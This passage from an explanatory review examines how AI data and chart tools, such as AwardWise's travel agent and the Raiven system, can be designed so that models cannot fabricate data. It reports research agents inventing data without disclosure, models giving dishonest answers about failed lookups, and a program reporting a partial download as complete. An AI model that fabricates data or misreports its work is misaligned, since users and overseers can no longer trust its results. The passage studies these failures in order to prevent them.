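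They also propose a delivery manifest, a short list of what a program requested, received and dropped. This would expose a download that covered only part of the requested period, like the one their own program reported as complete.

The best evidence for making failures explicit comes from the experiments with missing data. Sethi and colleagues sharply reduced dishonest answers by making the model first declare whether its lookup had succeeded. When Yang and colleagues removed the rules against stopping from their research agents' instructions, undisclosed fabrication became rarer, but the agents still made up data almost as often. Permission to fail is therefore a weaker safeguard than a program that halts on failure. The instructions in Zhou's system state that agents won't be penalized for reporting a failure. With weaker models in the main roles, the system recovered 12 of the 14 published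 quantities and reported the other two as not measured.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which restricting models to a set of tested tools raised their first-attempt success rate from about 5% to 82%, though on only seven hydrology tasks. One error the tools prevented was failing to adjust for the share of each map cell that was land. Without that adjustment, the resulting figure looked fine and was within a few per cent of the correct one. A provenance record would have listed the agent's steps, but only someone who knew the adjustment was necessary would have noticed it was missing.

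### Sending the rows past the model

In the customer version of AwardWise's travel agent, a program delivers the data instead. The model receives only the search settings and a count of the results. If a user asks for afternoon flights, the model turns the request into filter settings. The program applies the filter to the stored rows and sends the result straight to the screen, so the model can't mistype a flight number.

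Hoang used the same stored searches to compare this version, in which the program delivers the rows, with the test version, in which the model retypes the table. Of 339 answers from each version, 92.3% were fully correct with the program delivering the rows and 45.7% with the model retyping them. The versions also differed in where the rows were stored and what filtered them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of the three differences contributed.

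Switching to a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the retyping version's accuracy to 72% but cost five times as much per turn. For tables of more than 100 rows, almost every retyped answer was wrong, and each correct one cost $2.53, compared with $0.012 when the program delivered the rows. According to Hoang, developers had adopted program delivery to display data properly, without measuring its effect on accuracy.

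The remaining errors were mostly mistakes in translating the request, which weaker models made more often. Across three model families, the program-delivered version's accuracy ranged from 67.0% to 92.3%. If the model sets the filter to morning when the user asked for afternoon, every row is real but the table is wrong, and a chart drawn from it would contain substituted values. This error would be easier to find than a mistyped number because the filter setting is written down in one place.

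The design also limits what users can ask for, because a filter can apply only the conditions its developers provided. A model that reads the rows can at least attempt an unusual request.

### How Raiven keeps the model away from the data

Raiven applies the same idea to charts. Its work is divided as follows:

1. A program reads the uploaded file and lists its column names and data types, or the dimensions of a scan. If it can't read the file, the session doesn't start.
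2. The model uses this list and the user's request to fill in a form, one part at a time: the views, the kind of chart, and which column goes on which axis.
3. A program checks each part. It rejects columns that don't exist and columns whose type doesn't suit the chart, and asks the user for anything missing.
4. The model turns the completed form into a chart specification in Raiven's own language, RaivenDSL. The user can read and edit it.
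5. The compiler checks the specification, fills in defaults such as colours, and generates code that loads the file and draws the chart.

For the clinics, the specification would look roughly like this:

```
vis:
  data:
    cases = tbl("infections.csv", format="csv")
  view "infections":
    layer:
      from = cases
      mark = bar
      encode:
        x = "clinic"
        y = "infections"
```

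The specification contains none of the four counts and has no place for them, so the model can't miscopy the 12 or invent a 14. The specification also serves as much of a provenance record, since it names the file, the columns and the kind of mark. A user can check it in a few seconds, and one participant in the user study mentioned that they could read it quickly.

The first step in Raiven matters as much as the missing numbers, because an unreadable file ends the attempt before the model has done anything. Such a file therefore can't lead to invented data the way the skull scan did with other tools.

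### Is fabrication "impossible by construction"?

Irger and colleagues write that their design makes data fabrication "impossible by construction". This is true for a specification like the one above, as long as the compiler has no fallback of its own. Raiven's 0% hallucination rate is consistent with the claim, but a benchmark of 100 pages couldn't prove it.

The claim doesn't cover real values plotted in the wrong place. Suppose `infections.csv` also has a column called "tests". If the model writes `y = "tests"`, the specification passes every check because the column exists and contains numbers, but the chart shows tests where the user wanted infections. Raiven's instructions reduce this risk by forbidding the model to guess columns that the user hasn't named. The language's grammar also has a `where` clause, which appears to be a filter. If the compiler supports it, a wrong condition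 could leave a clinic out of the chart.

The compiler's defaults can also choose the wrong data. If the specification for a 3D volume doesn't name a variable, the compiler draws the first one in the file. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to see vorticity, a measure of how a fluid spins, but the first variable listed in the simulation data is "critq". If the specification omitted the variable, the compiler could draw critq instead. Because the model never receives the data values, it also can't catch errors such as the compiler sorting time steps incorrectly or failing to filter out empty values.

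The guarantee itself may also have a gap. RaivenDSL includes a data source called `func()`, which produces data from equations and needs no file. According to the appendix, many chart types also accept an inline table, which is written directly into the specification. Both features have legitimate uses, such as plotting a mathematical function, but a model could use either one to chart fabricated data without seeing the user's file.

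Irger and colleagues report no case of this, and the requirement to upload a readable file makes it less likely, but hiding the data from the model doesn't rule it out. A stricter compiler could reject both features unless the user had asked for them, and label any chart that used them. It would then be fair to call invented values "impossible", though a chart could still use the wrong columns.

### What Raiven gives up

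The restrictions that protect the data also limit the charts. Raiven offers 22 kinds of mark, with one way of drawing each, and accepts files of up to 100 MB. It can't animate a chart or link a 3D scene to an ordinary graph.

Raiven deliberately leaves out data preparation, which is its most important restriction for data fidelity. A user who wants each clinic's weekly mean has to calculate it first. For many of the benchmark's tasks, the researchers had already prepared tables of samples or summaries from the original scans. In everyday use, people might ask another AI tool to prepare such a table, and any value that tool invented would reach Raiven as part of a real file. A complete record of where each value came from would therefore have to start before the upload.

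Overall, five of the seven experts in the user study preferred Raiven, and none preferred their usual tools. But they favoured those tools for work that needed many revisions, a particular plotting library or changes to existing code. They also commonly complained that Raiven's questions could be clearer.

### When the file changes later

A specification that names a file is a reliable record only while the file stays the same. *RaivenTracks* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) adds a version history to Raiven. Each time a user draws a chart, the system saves the chart's specification, and the user can return to any saved version or start a new branch from it. Restoring a version reruns the saved specification without having the model reinterpret the conversation.

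The history doesn't save the data. If someone changes Clinic 1's count from 12 to 13 after making a chart, restoring the old chart shows a bar of 13, and nothing indicates that it used to be 12. A hash in the saved version would reveal the change but couldn't recover the old count. Hugie and colleagues conclude that full reproducibility would require snapshots of the data, each identified by a hash of its contents.

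Snapshots need far more space than specifications. A saved specification is usually under 2 KB, but a single Raiven dataset can be 20 times the 5 MB limit of the browser storage that holds the history. The snapshots would need storage elsewhere, which raises the question of who may keep copies of patients' records or other private data.

Hugie and colleagues tried the history with three visualization researchers, who all used it to return to earlier charts and build on them. The sessions lasted 20 to 30 minutes and used one dataset. Hugie and colleagues didn't test whether the history helps anyone discover a false value.
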